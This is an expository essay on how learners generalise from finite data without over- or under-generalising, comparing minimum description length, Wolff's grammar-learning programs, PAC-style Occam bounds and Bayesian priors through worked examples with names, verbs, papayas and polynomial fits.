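# Generalising from finite data without overgeneralising: compression, statistical learning theory and Bayesian inference

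## From a finite sample to a rule: two ways to go wrong

Generalisation is the step from a finite number of observed cases to a rule about unobserved ones. A child generalises when learning a language, a scientist when drawing a curve through measurements, and a machine-learning program when sorting new photographs after training on old ones. The learner can stay too close to the examples or go too far beyond them. One old proposal is that the rule giving the shortest complete description of the data usually avoids both errors. *Is there any Need to Mention Induction?* (Thornton, 2011) traces this idea through work by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, Jorma Rissanen in 1978 and Gerard Wolff in 1980, among others. Statistical learning theory and Bayesian inference use other terms to explain much of the same success in generalising.

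*Learning Syntax and Meanings Through Optimization and Distributional Analysis* (Wolff, 1988) depicts the child's version of the problem as three envelopes, one mostly inside the next. The smallest holds the utterances the child has heard, a large but finite sample. The middle one holds the infinitely many utterances in the language. The largest holds all possible utterances, including those no speaker of the language would accept. The child has to generalise from the smallest envelope to the middle one without going beyond it.

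A learner under-generalises when it rejects correct utterances that were not in the sample, and over-generalises when it accepts incorrect ones. English-speaking children over-generalise when they say "hitted" or "gooses". The same child can make both mistakes at once, for example by accepting "mouses" while rejecting "mice".

Wolff, who also wrote programs that learn grammars from raw text, pointed out why it is so hard to tell where to stop generalising. Correct new utterances and incorrect ones both have a frequency of zero in the sample of language a child has heard. Yet children seem to manage without anyone reliably correcting them.

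Suppose, as in Wolff's example, that a child has heard "John sings", "Mary sings" and "John dances". A natural grammar for these sentences is a name followed by a verb, which also produces "Mary dances", a sentence nobody has said. To keep the counting easy, suppose also that the only possible utterances are the 16 two-word strings that can be made from these four words. The language consists of the four strings that put a name before a verb.

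| Hypothesis | Strings accepted | Heard sentences accepted | Correct strings rejected | Wrong strings let in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list of what was heard | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A name, then a verb | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything goes | 16 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 12 |

All three hypotheses (a hypothesis is one candidate rule, grammar, classifier or probability distribution) fit the sample perfectly, and so does every other set of strings that includes the three heard sentences. Each of the other 13 strings can be in or out, so there are 2^13, or 8,192, such sets, and only one of them is the language. More sentences would rule out many of these sets, but never "anything goes", which accepts whatever the child hears next.

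Requiring a perfect fit to the sample can also be a mistake. In Wolff's picture, the smallest envelope (what a child hears) lies partly outside the middle one (the language), because some of what the child hears is not in the language. *The SP theory of intelligence: an overview* (Wolff, 2013) calls this part "dirty data", such as incomplete sentences, false starts and mispronounced words. A learner that accepted everything it heard would learn these errors along with the language.

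### Overfitting is not always under-generalisation

Overfitting means fitting accidents of the sample, and underfitting means missing regularities in it. *The SP theory of intelligence: distinctive features and advantages* (2015), a later paper in Wolff's research programme, equates under-generalisation with overfitting and over-generalisation with underfitting. In its example, a learner of the concept "horse" under-generalises by recognising only horses very like the ones already seen, and over-generalises by calling cows and sheep horses.

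The match is fair for learning a set from positive examples, where the learner sees only examples of what belongs. The list in the table rejects too much because it fits only the sentences that happened to come up, while "anything goes" misses the regularity and accepts too much.

When the sample includes labelled examples of both kinds, overfitting can mean accepting too much, and underfitting can mean accepting too little. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) imagines a newcomer to a Pacific island who must learn to tell tasty papayas from bad ones by colour and softness, where half of all papayas are tasty. A rule that memorises the papayas already tasted and calls every other papaya bad makes no mistakes on the sample but is wrong about half of the rest. It overfits, and all its mistakes are rejections. If the rule instead calls every unfamiliar papaya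 tasty, it overfits just as badly, but all its mistakes are acceptances. A rule that calls every papaya bad underfits, because it misses the regularity entirely, yet it accepts nothing. A curve that bends to pass through every noisy measurement also overfits, but it runs too high in some places and too low in others, and it doesn't define a set that could be too large or too small.

Writers on AI sometimes use these words differently. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), a model undergeneralises when an irrelevant change in its input, such as a disturbance to the camera, disrupts its output. It overgeneralises when it ignores differences that matter and so makes confident false predictions. The best-known examples are the "hallucinations" of language models. These failures are related to the ones Wolff describes, but a theorem about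 one kind will not necessarily apply to the other.

### Why the data cannot do the choosing

David Hume raised the general problem in 1739. Bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, but expecting the next loaf to do the same seems to require assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument, pure reasoning cannot establish that assumption, because nature could change its course without contradiction, and an appeal to past experience would already rely on it.

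Exactly half of the 8,192 sets contain "Mary dances", and exactly half contain "dances Mary". A learner who treated all the sets as equally likely would therefore have no more reason to accept the first than the second. The "no-free-lunch" theorems prove something similar for learning in general. As Thornton summarises them, no principle of induction does better than random guessing when averaged over all possible scenarios. Telling the learner to pick the uniform or natural continuation doesn't help much, because what counts as uniform may depend on the vocabulary. Nelson Goodman made this point with his puzzle about the invented colour word "grue".

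So a learner who generalises at all must favour some hypotheses over others before seeing the data. Working out which ones to favour, and what the learner can expect from doing so, takes a little coding theory and probability.

### Bits, codes and priors

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking out one of the 16 strings above takes four bits, because 2^4 = 16. When outcomes are not equally likely, the ideal code length for an outcome of probability p is log2(1/p) bits, so halving the probability adds one bit. An outcome of probability 1/2 gets 1 bit, one of probability 1/8 gets 3 bits, and one of probability 1/100 gets about 6.6 bits.

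Codewords of different lengths can be ambiguous when someone sends several in a row. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with Alice sending messages to Bob. If 0 stands for "John", 1 for "Mary" and 01 for "sings", Bob cannot tell whether 01 means "sings" or "John Mary". A prefix code removes the ambiguity by not allowing any codeword to be the beginning of another. If 0 stands for "John", 10 for "sings", 110 for "Mary" and 111 for "dances", then 010 can only mean "John sings" and 110111 can only mean "Mary dances".

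This rule has a price, and Kraft's inequality states it exactly. A prefix code with codewords of lengths l1, l2, l3 and so on exists if and only if

2^(−l1) + 2^(−l2) + 2^(−l3) + … ≤ 1.

The four codewords above have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, which give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. This is the maximum, so adding a fifth codeword requires lengthening at least one of the existing four.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) illustrates the inequality using the line from 0 to 1. A codeword of length l takes up a stretch of length 2^(−l), so the codeword 0 takes the left half, 10 takes the next quarter, and so on. If no codeword begins another, the stretches do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given lengths that satisfy the inequality, one can cut off stretches of the right sizes from the left, longest first, and read off the codewords.

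Probabilities also divide up a total of 1, so a prefix code and a probability distribution are close to the same thing. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* states that every distribution P has a code with lengths log2(1/P), and every such code has a corresponding distribution. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, but rounding up adds less than one bit to each. Grünwald adds that if the data come from P, this code has the smallest expected length. Suppose that "John", "sings", "Mary" and "dances" made up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the words a child hears. The code above would then average 1.75 bits per word, compared with 2 bits for a code that gave all four words the same length.

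A code can describe hypotheses as well as words. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits it takes to state it in a code fixed beforehand, and Kraft's inequality lets us turn those lengths into weights. If a code states "a name, then a verb" in 2 bits and "anything goes" in 3, the weights are 1/4 and 1/8. A learner can use these weights as a prior, which is the set of weights it gives to hypotheses before seeing the data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this correspondence between length and weight to interpret a measure of complexity as a prior. The code has to be fixed beforehand because someone who chose it after looking at the data could give any favourite hypothesis a one-bit name, which would make its short length meaningless.

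### Error on the sample and error on new cases

The other set of tools concerns mistakes. The standard assumption is independent sampling from one distribution, meaning that all examples, including the new cases, come from the same source and are unaffected by earlier draws. Someone judging the island's papayas would satisfy this assumption by picking them at random from the whole crop, but not by picking them all from one tree. Ilievski and colleagues note that the main mathematical theories of generalisation rest on this assumption and that no general guarantees exist without it.

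Given the assumption, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define the true risk of a hypothesis as its probability of error on a new case, and its training error as its error rate on the sample. A rule that misjudges 3 of the 20 papayas tasted so far has a training error of 0.15. Its true risk may be 0.3, but the learner cannot measure this directly.

If a hypothesis is chosen before the sample is drawn, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its true risk, because theHYPOTHESIS's chance of misclassifying each example equals that risk. But a learner chooses a hypothesis because it fits the sample, so its training error can be well below its true risk. The memorising rule, for example, has zero training error on any sample but a true risk of one half. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's first remedy is to fix a hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses the learner may choose from, before seeing the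 sample. For the papayas, the class might contain only rules that classify a papaya as tasty when its colour and softness both fall within certain limits.

### What "usually" can mean

No method avoids both errors every time, so we can claim only that a method usually does, and "usually" can refer to quite different guarantees.

A learner can be expected to find an accurate rule only with high probability, because a random sample may be unrepresentative. On an island where 70% of papayas are tasty, a newcomer who tries five at random has about one chance in 400 of finding all five bad, and may then reasonably conclude that papayas taste bad. In the model that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call "probably approximately correct" learning, the learner must therefore reach a true risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, there is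 at least a 99% chance of drawing a sample that leads to a rule with at most 5% errors on new cases.

A guarantee about the average is weaker. A learner can have an average true risk of 1% while being perfect on 98 samples out of 100 and no better than a coin toss on the other two. If the average is taken over possible truths, weighted by a prior, a method can have an excellent average and still do badly whenever the prior gave little weight to the truth.

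Success in the limit means only that, as examples accumulate without end, the learner eventually settles on a correct hypothesis and keeps it. There may be no way to tell when that has happened. A learner could succeed in the limit even if it just repeated back its list for the first million sentences before starting to look for a grammar, but that method would be useless to a child.

The three accounts differ in where they put the preference that the data cannot supply, and in what they guarantee. The compression account, best known as the minimum description length principle (MDL), picks the hypothesis that minimises the total number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and to state the data with its help. Statistical learning theory restricts how much the hypothesis class can fit, so that a low training error becomes good evidence of a low true risk. A Bayesian learner multiplies the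 prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed data, which favours hypotheses that did not spread their probability over many outcomes that did not occur.

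## How the shortest total description settles on a rule

Suppose someone has written down everything a child heard and wants to send it to a friend in as few bits as possible. The friend knows the words but not the grammar. The sender can state a grammar first and then use it to abbreviate the sentences. Such a message is a two-part code, and its length is G + E, where G is the number of bits needed to state the grammar and E is the number needed to state the sentences once the friend has the grammar. In its simplest form, MDL minimises this sum.

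Wolff described two extreme grammars. One allows any string of letters of any length. G is small, but the sender must spell out every letter, so E is as long as the original text. The other has a single rule that contains everything the child heard. One short reference to that rule reproduces the whole text, so E is close to zero, but G is as long as the text. Minimising G alone would lead a learner to the first grammar, which over-generalises as far as a grammar can, and minimising E alone would lead to the second, which does not generalise at all. Wolff (2003) explains in *Unsupervised Learning in a Framework of Information Compression by Multiple Alignment* that minimising the sum of G and E guards against both extremes.

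### Eight names and eight verbs

We can do the sums for a larger version of the John-and-Mary example, with eight names and eight verbs. A correct sentence is any name followed by any verb. The 16 words make 256 two-word strings, and 64 of these are correct. The child hears n sentences, each picked at random from the 64.

The rule "anything goes" takes almost no bits to state, so we can count G as zero. Picking one string out of 256 takes 8 bits, so the total for n sentences is 8n bits.

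For the rule "a name, then a verb", the sender has to say which words are names and which are verbs. One bit per word is enough, so G is 16 bits. Each sentence then takes 6 bits instead of 8, three to pick one of the eight names and three to pick the verb. The total for n sentences is 16 + 6n bits.

Listing the heard sentences takes 8 bits for each distinct sentence. If d of them are distinct, identifying each of the n sentences in the order they were heard takes log2 d bits, so the total is 8d + n log2 d bits.

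| Sentences heard | Distinct sentences (typical) | Anything goes | A name, then a verb | The list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 | 88 |
| 20 | 17 | 160 | 136 | about 218 |
| 500 | 64 | 4,000 | 3,016 | 3,512 |

After four sentences, the rule "anything goes" gives the shortest description, but it allows 192 wrong strings. After eight sentences, the correct rule gives an equally short description. From the ninth sentence onwards, the correct rule gives the shortest description, by a margin that grows by 2 bits with every sentence.

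When data are few, the shortest description tends to use a rule that is too broad. A narrower rule takes longer to state and shortens the encoding of each sentence only a little, so it reduces the total length only once there are enough sentences. A child who used this criterion would accept too much at first and become stricter with more evidence.

The list does badly for a different reason, which is its own length. After about 250 sentences it gives a shorter total description than "anything goes", and once the child has heard all 64 distinct sentences, it accepts exactly the same strings as the correct rule. But the list takes 512 bits to write down, while the rule takes 16, and more data won't reduce that difference.

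The list can still be shorter than the rule if the sample is repetitive. If a child heard 20 sentences but only three different ones, the list would take about 56 bits and the name-verb rule would still take 136. The list is shorter as long as nine or fewer of the 20 sentences are distinct. That seems right, because someone who kept hearing the same three sentences would have good reason to suspect they were fixed phrases.

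The exact crossing point depends on the code. For example, there are 12,870 ways to choose which eight of the 16 words are names, so a more efficient code could use 13.7 bits for the choice instead of 16. The rule would then overtake "anything goes" at seven sentences. The totals also leave out the few bits needed to specify the kind of grammar and the number of sentences.

The table also gives the learner the correct sorting of the words, which a real learner would have to find. There are 2^16 ways to sort 16 words into two classes, and each takes 16 bits to state. Any sorting that puts a heard word in the wrong class fails to produce at least one heard sentence, so the sample rules it out. But the sample gives no evidence about words the child has not heard. After 20 sentences there will be about one such word on average, and putting it in the wrong class barely changes the total.

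This matters more with a larger vocabulary. With 1,000 names and 1,000 verbs, the rule takes 2,000 bits to state and still saves 2 bits per sentence, so it makes up for its own length after 1,000 sentences, only a thousandth of the million in the language. But by then the child would have met only about 63% of the words, and would have to guess which of the others are names and which are verbs.

### Keeping the grammar and discarding the encoding

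Once a learner has found the shortest description, it still has to turn it into a rule for new cases. Wolff (2018), in *Software engineering and the SP Theory of Intelligence*, gives a three-step procedure:

1. Compress the raw data as much as possible.
2. Divide the result into a grammar, which holds the recurring features of the data, and an encoding of the data in terms of that grammar.
3. Discard the encoding and keep the grammar.

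In the example with 20 sentences, the shortest description takes 136 bits, 16 for the grammar and 120 for the encoding. The encoding records which sentences the child happened to hear, and in what order. Only the grammar, which sorts the words into names and verbs, helps with the next sentence. If the learner had chosen the list instead and discarded the encoding, it would have had 17 sentences and no way to produce an eighteenth.

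The encoding is still needed to choose the grammar, because minimising G alone would select "anything goes". Wolff proposes using the resulting grammar for other data "with the same general characteristics", which is an informal version of the assumption that new cases come from the same source as old ones.

### Why rare errors drop out

Real samples contain mistakes. Suppose that one of the 20 strings the child heard was "dances Mary", from an adult who had started one sentence and finished another. The name-verb rule cannot produce this string. The sender can keep the rule anyway and treat the string as an exception, by giving its position among the 20 (4.3 bits) and then spelling it out as one of the 256 possible strings (8 bits). The total is

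16 + (19 × 6) + 4.3 + 8 = 142.3 bits,

plus a bit or two to say that there is one exception. "Anything goes" accommodates the mistake without any special treatment, but it still costs 160 bits. So the rule survives, and the mistake goes into the encoding, which the learner then throws away.

The sender could instead add "dances Mary" to the grammar as a special case. But spelling it out there would take the same 8 bits, and the encoding would still have to record where it occurred. An entry that the sender uses only once saves nothing. If the same string occurred five times, storing it once would save four spellings, or 32 bits, less a small overhead for the extra entry, so it would belong in the grammar. Wolff similarly points out that in real languages, an error that is not rare is likely to become a feature of a dialect, and people stop regarding it as an error. Irregular forms such as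 "mice" can also belong in a grammar if they are common enough to be worth storing.

This method can tolerate a lot of noise if the errors are scattered. Suppose a fraction p of a long sample consists of random strings that seldom repeat. Marking which sentences are exceptions takes H(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p)) bits per sentence, and each exception needs 8 bits instead of 6. The average is therefore 6 + 2p + H(p) bits per sentence, which is below 8 when p is below one half. But this works only if each particular error is rare. If a child's whole family made the same mistake, compression would give the child no reason to treat it as a mistake.

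There is little evidence that working programs handle noise this way. Wolff reported that his two language-learning programs, MK10 and SNPR, were "quite insensitive to errors" in their data, whether omissions, additions or substitutions. But his example showed SNPR coping with sentences missing from the sample, which is a different problem from coping with wrong ones. *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may help* (2020) repeats the claim and describes the experiments as informal.

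*The SP theory of intelligence* gives an example in which the SP model correctly analyses "two kittens play" despite a missing "w" in "two", an "m" in place of the "n" in "kittens" and an extra "x" in "play". However, Wolff had given the model a correct grammar beforehand, so the example does not show whether it could have learned the grammar from damaged sentences.

### What Wolff's programs learned

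MK10, a program Wolff developed in the 1970s, searches for words in text without spaces or punctuation. *Towards a Theory of Cognition and Computing*, Swann's 1992 review of Wolff's book of the same name, describes the algorithm. The program starts with single letters as its units, counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs in the text, and joins the most frequent pair into a new unit. It then repeats the process with the enlarged set of units. Given "abcabc", it could first join "a" and "b" and then join "ab" and "c". This compresses the text because a short code for a frequent chunk saves bits every time the chunk appears.

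Wolff ran MK10 on 10,000 letters from a book in the Ladybird series for children learning to read. The units it found matched the real words closely, far better than chance. MK10 did poorly at finding phrases in ordinary text. It did much better on 7,600 words of Margaret Drabble's novel *Jerusalem the Golden*, but only after a person had replaced every word with a symbol for its grammatical class. These results suggest that a search for frequent chunks can find units that people consider natural. They provide little evidence about generalisation, since MK10 only divides up the text it is given and does not determine which new sentences are acceptable.

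SNPR, the successor to MK10, does generalise. It adds three operations, which we can follow using the earlier sentences "John sings", "Mary sings" and "John dances":

- Folding: "John" and "Mary" both occur before "sings", so SNPR puts them in a class and stores the shared context once.
- Generalisation: it substitutes the class for its members elsewhere. "John dances" becomes "John or Mary dances", so the grammar now produces "Mary dances".
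- Rebuilding: it checks each class in each context where the class appears. If some member never occurs in that context, SNPR removes it there and leaves it in place elsewhere.

SNPR uses rebuilding to correct over-generalisations without a teacher. Wolff's example is a grammar that has learned "houses" and "roses" and also produces "mouses". Adults almost never say "mouses", so SNPR removes "mous" from that context. "Mary dances" is also absent from the sample, but SNPR keeps it because, once the grammar has the form "a name, then a verb", it checks the names and the verbs separately. "Mary" occurs as a name in that structure and "dances" occurs as a verb, so SNPR removes neither. However, a correct word may be missing from a context by chance, especially in a small sample, and SNPR would remove it too. Wolff acknowledged that a program of this kind might eliminate sentences that native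 speakers would accept, and that such failures could be very hard to detect.

The main test used an artificial language with sentences such as "David loves Mary" and "we walk fast". Wolff removed every instance of two sentences from the sample, ran the words together without spaces and gave the text to SNPR. The program recovered the original grammar. It made many wrong generalisations but corrected them all, and it kept all the right ones, including those needed to produce the two missing sentences.

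This is the behaviour we want, but on a very small scale. Wolff (1988), in *Learning Syntax and Meanings*, says that the grammar generates 64 sentences, but the grammar printed there generates only 16, because it has two sentence patterns, each with three positions and two possible words at each position. According to Swann, the sample was a string of 2,500 characters, and this was the only one of several miniature grammars on which SNPR was reasonably successful. Swann also reports that SNPR does not work on natural language. Wolff gives a milder account, in which SNPR found some categories that corresponded fairly well to English ones but needed impractically long runs to get useful results.

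Another problem with using SNPR as evidence for the compression criterion is that the program never calculates G or E. *The SP theory of intelligence* describes it as "designed to minimise (G + E)", and *Unifying Computing and Cognition*, an account of the SP theory and its applications, calls minimum length encoding the key to how SNPR corrects its over-generalisations. But in 1988 Wolff wrote that the program does not explicitly use grammar size or compression, and that its efficiency appeared to emerge from the way the algorithm works. He was also using a somewhat different criterion at the time, the ratio between how well a grammar compresses data and how large the grammar is. Swann points out that it would have been easy to measure whether SNPR maximised this ratio, and that Wolff never did so. SNPR's one clear success therefore supports a set of frequency-based operations, which may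 or may not find the shortest description.

The later SP model does calculate G + E. It starts by storing a sentence such as "thatboyruns" whole. When "thatgirlruns" arrives, it lines the two up, splits off "that", "boy", "girl" and "runs", and creates a pattern in which either "boy" or "girl" can fill the middle. It produces many candidate grammars this way, most of them bad, and periodically discards those with high totals. *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may help* reports a test in which leaving "marywalks" out of a small set of sentences made no difference to the best grammar the model found. So the grammar still produced the missing sentence. This demonstrates the criterion directly, but the paper again describes such tests as informal, and the problem is about as small as the one with John and Mary.

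*The SP theory of intelligence* acknowledges that the SP model cannot learn intermediate levels of grammar, such as phrases and clauses, or dependencies that stretch across other words, like the one between "winds" and "are" in "Winds from the West are strong". Wolff thinks these problems can be solved, but he also observes that the model does much the same things as SNPR, with similar limitations.

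No program of this kind is guaranteed to find the shortest description. There are too many possible grammars to check them all, so Wolff relies on search methods that keep the most promising candidates and settle for one that is good enough. If a program learns a bad grammar, the criterion may be wrong, or the search may have missed a better grammar with a lower total. Success is also hard to define. Wolff warned that the grammar used to produce an artificial text is only one of many that could have produced it, and may not be the best.

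In the 1988 chapter he also noted one conflict between his theory and children's behaviour. SNPR builds larger structures by joining neighbouring pieces, so a child who learned this way could say "hit the ball" only after joining "the" to one of the words beside it. But children say "hit ball", leaving out the middle word.

### Where the idea came from

Wolff credits the principle to Solomonoff, Rissanen, and Chris Wallace and David Boulton, who published in 1968. They were working on different problems. Solomonoff wanted a general theory of prediction. He considered all the programs that could have produced the data and gave the shorter ones more weight, so his method combines many hypotheses instead of selecting one. Wallace and Boulton wanted to sort objects into classes. They judged a classification by the length of a message that first described the classes and then used them to describe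 the objects. This became the minimum message length principle, which explicitly uses a Bayesian prior to design the code. Rissanen proposed choosing among statistical models by the length of their description of the data, and his approach became MDL. He wanted a criterion that would make sense even to someone who did not believe any of the models was true.

Wolff tried several ways of finding words in text, and frequency worked best. He recognised that MK10 was compressing its input only after he had built it.

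### How precisely to state a number

The name-verb grammar contains only yes-or-no facts, so its length is easy to count. A curve's coefficients are real numbers, which can have endless digits, so the sender has to round them to keep the description finite. The best amount of rounding depends on how much data there is.

Take the simplest case, in which the sender states the average of n measurements and then the measurements themselves. The measurements scatter around the true value with a bell-shaped distribution of standard deviation σ. The sender rounds the average to the nearest point on a grid with spacing w. Halving w doubles the number of grid points and so adds one bit to the first part of the message. A coarser grid lengthens the second part, because the code then centres on a slightly wrong value. If the rounding error is e, the measurements take n e²/(2σ² ln 2) extra bits. The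 average value of e² for a grid with spacing w is w²/12, so the expected extra cost is

n w² / (24σ² ln 2) bits.

Adding the two bit counts and minimising the sum gives a best spacing of w = σ√(12/n), which is about a third of σ with 100 measurements and about a sixth with 400. Quadrupling the data halves the spacing, so picking a grid point takes one more bit. In general, the number of grid points grows in proportion to √n, and picking one takes log2 √n = ½ log2 n bits, plus an amount that does not depend on n.

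A well-behaved model with k parameters needs about (k/2) log2 n bits, k times as many as a model with one parameter. Rissanen derived this penalty in 1978, and Gideon Schwarz derived an equivalent one from a Bayesian argument the same year.

Suppose that n = 100 measurements come from a parabola plus random noise. The candidates are a straight line with two coefficients, a parabola with three, and a ninth-degree polynomial with ten. If the noise is bell-shaped, encoding the measurements takes (n/2) log2(mean squared error) bits plus a constant that is the same for all three curves. Every curve also needs a parameter for the size of the noise, so that parameter does not affect the comparison. Each coefficient takes ½ log2 100, or about 3.3 bits. The errors below are invented but realistic.

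| Curve | Coefficients | Mean squared error | Bits for the data, relative to the parabola | Bits for the coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 2.00 | 50.0 | 6.6 | 56.6 |
| Parabola | 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Ninth degree | 10 | 0.93 | −5.2 | 33.2 | 28.0 |

The ninth-degree polynomial fits the sample best because it can take the shape of any parabola and still has seven coefficients left to fit the noise. But those seven coefficients take 23 bits to state and shorten the rest of the description by only 5. The straight line needs 3 fewer bits for coefficients than the parabola, but it misses the bend, which adds 50 bits to the rest of the description. A curve through all 100 points corresponds to the list of heard sentences. It would need about 100 coefficients, precise enough to reproduce every measurement, and stating them would take roughly as many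 bits as listing the measurements.

With little data, the shortest description can again be too simple. If the bend were so slight that the straight line had a mean squared error of 1.05, the parabola would save only 0.035 bits per measurement. With 50 measurements it would save 1.8 bits, less than the 2.8 bits needed to describe its extra coefficient, so the straight line would give the shorter total description. With 200 measurements it would save 7 bits and the extra coefficient would take 3.8, so the parabola would give the shorter total.

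The formula is an approximation for large samples. The amount it leaves out does not grow with n, but with only a dozen measurements it can easily be large enough to change the ranking. The formula also assumes that each parameter has a distinct effect on the predictions, so that more data allow a more precise estimate of it. Some models violate this assumption. Later versions of MDL often avoid stating parameters by using Bayesian mixture codes, which average over the possible parameter values, or prequential codes, which encode each observation with a prediction based on the earlier ones.

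## Why a short description is evidence about unseen cases

A short hypothesis that fits a large sample is likely to do well on unseen examples too, because there are few short hypotheses. A bad hypothesis will probably get at least one example in a large sample wrong, and with so few short ones, it is unlikely that any bad one fits the whole sample by luck. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) used this argument in *Occam's razor* to prove that a program can learn efficiently if it can quickly find a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits its data.

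### The counting argument

Suppose a source produces random two-word strings from the eight names and eight verbs, a tenth of them correct sentences, and a teacher labels each string as correct or wrong. After 200 strings, a learner has typically seen about 20 correct ones, 17 of them distinct. The 16-bit name-verb rule and a list that accepts only those 17 strings both fit all 200 labels, but the list takes 136 bits, at 8 bits per string.

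Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give a proof that comes down to three steps:

1. Take one hypothesis whose true risk is more than ε. It labels a random case correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent cases with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most 2^L hypotheses with descriptions of L bits. The chance that at least one bad hypothesis among them fits the whole sample is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 2^L e^(−εm).
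3. Set this equal to δ, the chance of failure we are willing to accept, and solve for ε:

ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit hypothesis that fits the sample has a true risk of at most ε.

For the name-verb rule at 95% confidence, this gives (11.1 + 3.0)/200, or about 7%. A rule that is wrong more than 7% of the time has less than one chance in 1.3 million of fitting all 200 labels. There are 65,536 rules of 16 bits, so the chance that at least one rule that bad fits all the labels is at most one in 20.

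The second step assumes that all the hypotheses have the same length. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* proves the version for mixed lengths. Each hypothesis of length L is assigned a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L) and its own matching ε. By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most δ, the total acceptable failure probability. The formula therefore holds for all hypotheses at once, and the learner can look at the data before choosing one. If the code can express the true rule, the shortest hypothesis that fits the data is no longer than that rule. A learner who picks the shortest fit therefore gets a guarantee based on the true rule's length without knowing that length.

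| Labelled strings | Hypothesis | Bits | Error at most (95% confidence) | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | A name, then a verb | 16 | 7.0% | 0 |
| 200 | The list | 136 | 49% | 7.3% |
| 2,000 | A name, then a verb | 16 | 0.7% | 0 |
| 2,000 | The list | 488 | 17% | 0.5% |

The guarantees are upper limits on error, and here they are far above the actual error. The shorter list misses 47 of the 64 correct sentences, but its actual error is 7.3% because correct sentences make up only a tenth of the cases. A high limit means that the sample provides little assurance about a hypothesis, but the hypothesis may still be accurate.

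A large hypothesis class doesn't necessarily do much harm. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* points out that making a class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the length of each hypothesis. That raises the limit by 7 percentage points with 200 examples and by 0.07 points with 20,000.

A short rule that fits the labels also compresses them, because anyone with the strings and the rule can work out all 200 labels, which would otherwise take 200 bits to write down. The formula guarantees an error below 50% only if the rule takes less than 140 bits. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* (1994) gives the extreme case of a table that stores every example with its label. Here the table would take 1,800 bits, and the formula would limit its error to 625%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%.

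Kearns and Vazirani therefore require the hypothesis's description to grow more slowly than the sample. If the description takes m^β bits for m examples, β must be below 1. Ignoring the confidence term, 48 examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 10% when β = 0.5, but the same guarantee takes about 260 million when β = 0.9.

### What the guarantee assumes

The learner has to fix the code before seeing the data. If it assigned a one-bit codeword to the 17-string list afterwards, the calculated limit on the list's error would be 1.8%, a quarter of the actual error.

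The examples also have to be independent. If the source repeated every string ten times in a row, 200 strings would contain only 20 independent draws, and the limit for the name-verb rule would rise from 7% to 70%.

The guarantees require new cases to come from the same source as the sample, but that source can be anything. Two rules can fit the same data and have similar guarantees yet disagree about cases the source rarely or never produces. For example, if the source produced only correct sentences, the rule "anything goes" would have a true risk of zero, because there would be no incorrect strings for it to accept.

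The theorem applies to short hypotheses even if they are not simple in any ordinary sense. Before seeing the data, someone could assign 16-bit codewords to 65,536 arbitrary lists of strings. Any of those lists that then fitted all 200 labels would get the same 7% guarantee as the name-verb rule. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts theorems of this kind but disputes that they justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a philosophical paper, warns that the original articles and textbooks could easily lead readers to think the theorems justify the principle.

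I think this objection is right about what the theorem proves. A good fit is informative when the hypothesis comes from a small set that the learner fixed in advance, whatever the hypotheses in it look like. But a small set of arbitrary lists would almost never contain one that fits. The name-verb rule is useful because it is short in a code fixed beforehand and consistent with the data. The theorem does not explain why the world contains regularities with short descriptions in the codes people use.

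### When no short rule fits perfectly

Often no short rule fits every label in the sample. For a hypothesis chosen in advance, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its training error is lower than its true risk by t or more. That chance is at most e^(−2mt²). Setting it equal to the hypothesis's share of the failure probability, δ × 2^(−L), and adding up the shares as before gives a limit that holds for every hypothesis at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

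true risk ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For a 16-bit rule and 200 strings, the second term is 19 percentage points, so a rule that gets 5% of the sample wrong has a true risk of at most 24%. This guarantee is much weaker than the 7% for a perfect fit. It also improves more slowly, since four times as much data halves the second term but quarters the limit for a perfect fit. Langford (2005), in a tutorial on such bounds, uses exact binomial probabilities to get a sharper version and proves that nobody can improve it without additional information.

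The second term protects only against overfitting. The rule that rejects every string takes almost no bits to state, but it gets 10% of the labels wrong because a tenth of the strings are correct. The formula limits its true risk to about 19% with 200 strings and about 11% with 20,000, but no amount of data will bring the limit below 10%. "Anything goes" is just as short and gets 90% of the labels wrong, and its short description is good evidence that it will do about as badly on new strings. To avoid underfitting, the learner also has to find a hypothesis with a low training error, and the bound does not guarantee that any short hypothesis has one.

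*PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) extended the argument from hypotheses to messages. In its setup, m + n labelled examples are split at random into m training examples and n test examples. A sender and a receiver both have all the examples without their labels. The sender transmits a message that specifies a label for every example, using a code that the two fixed before the split.

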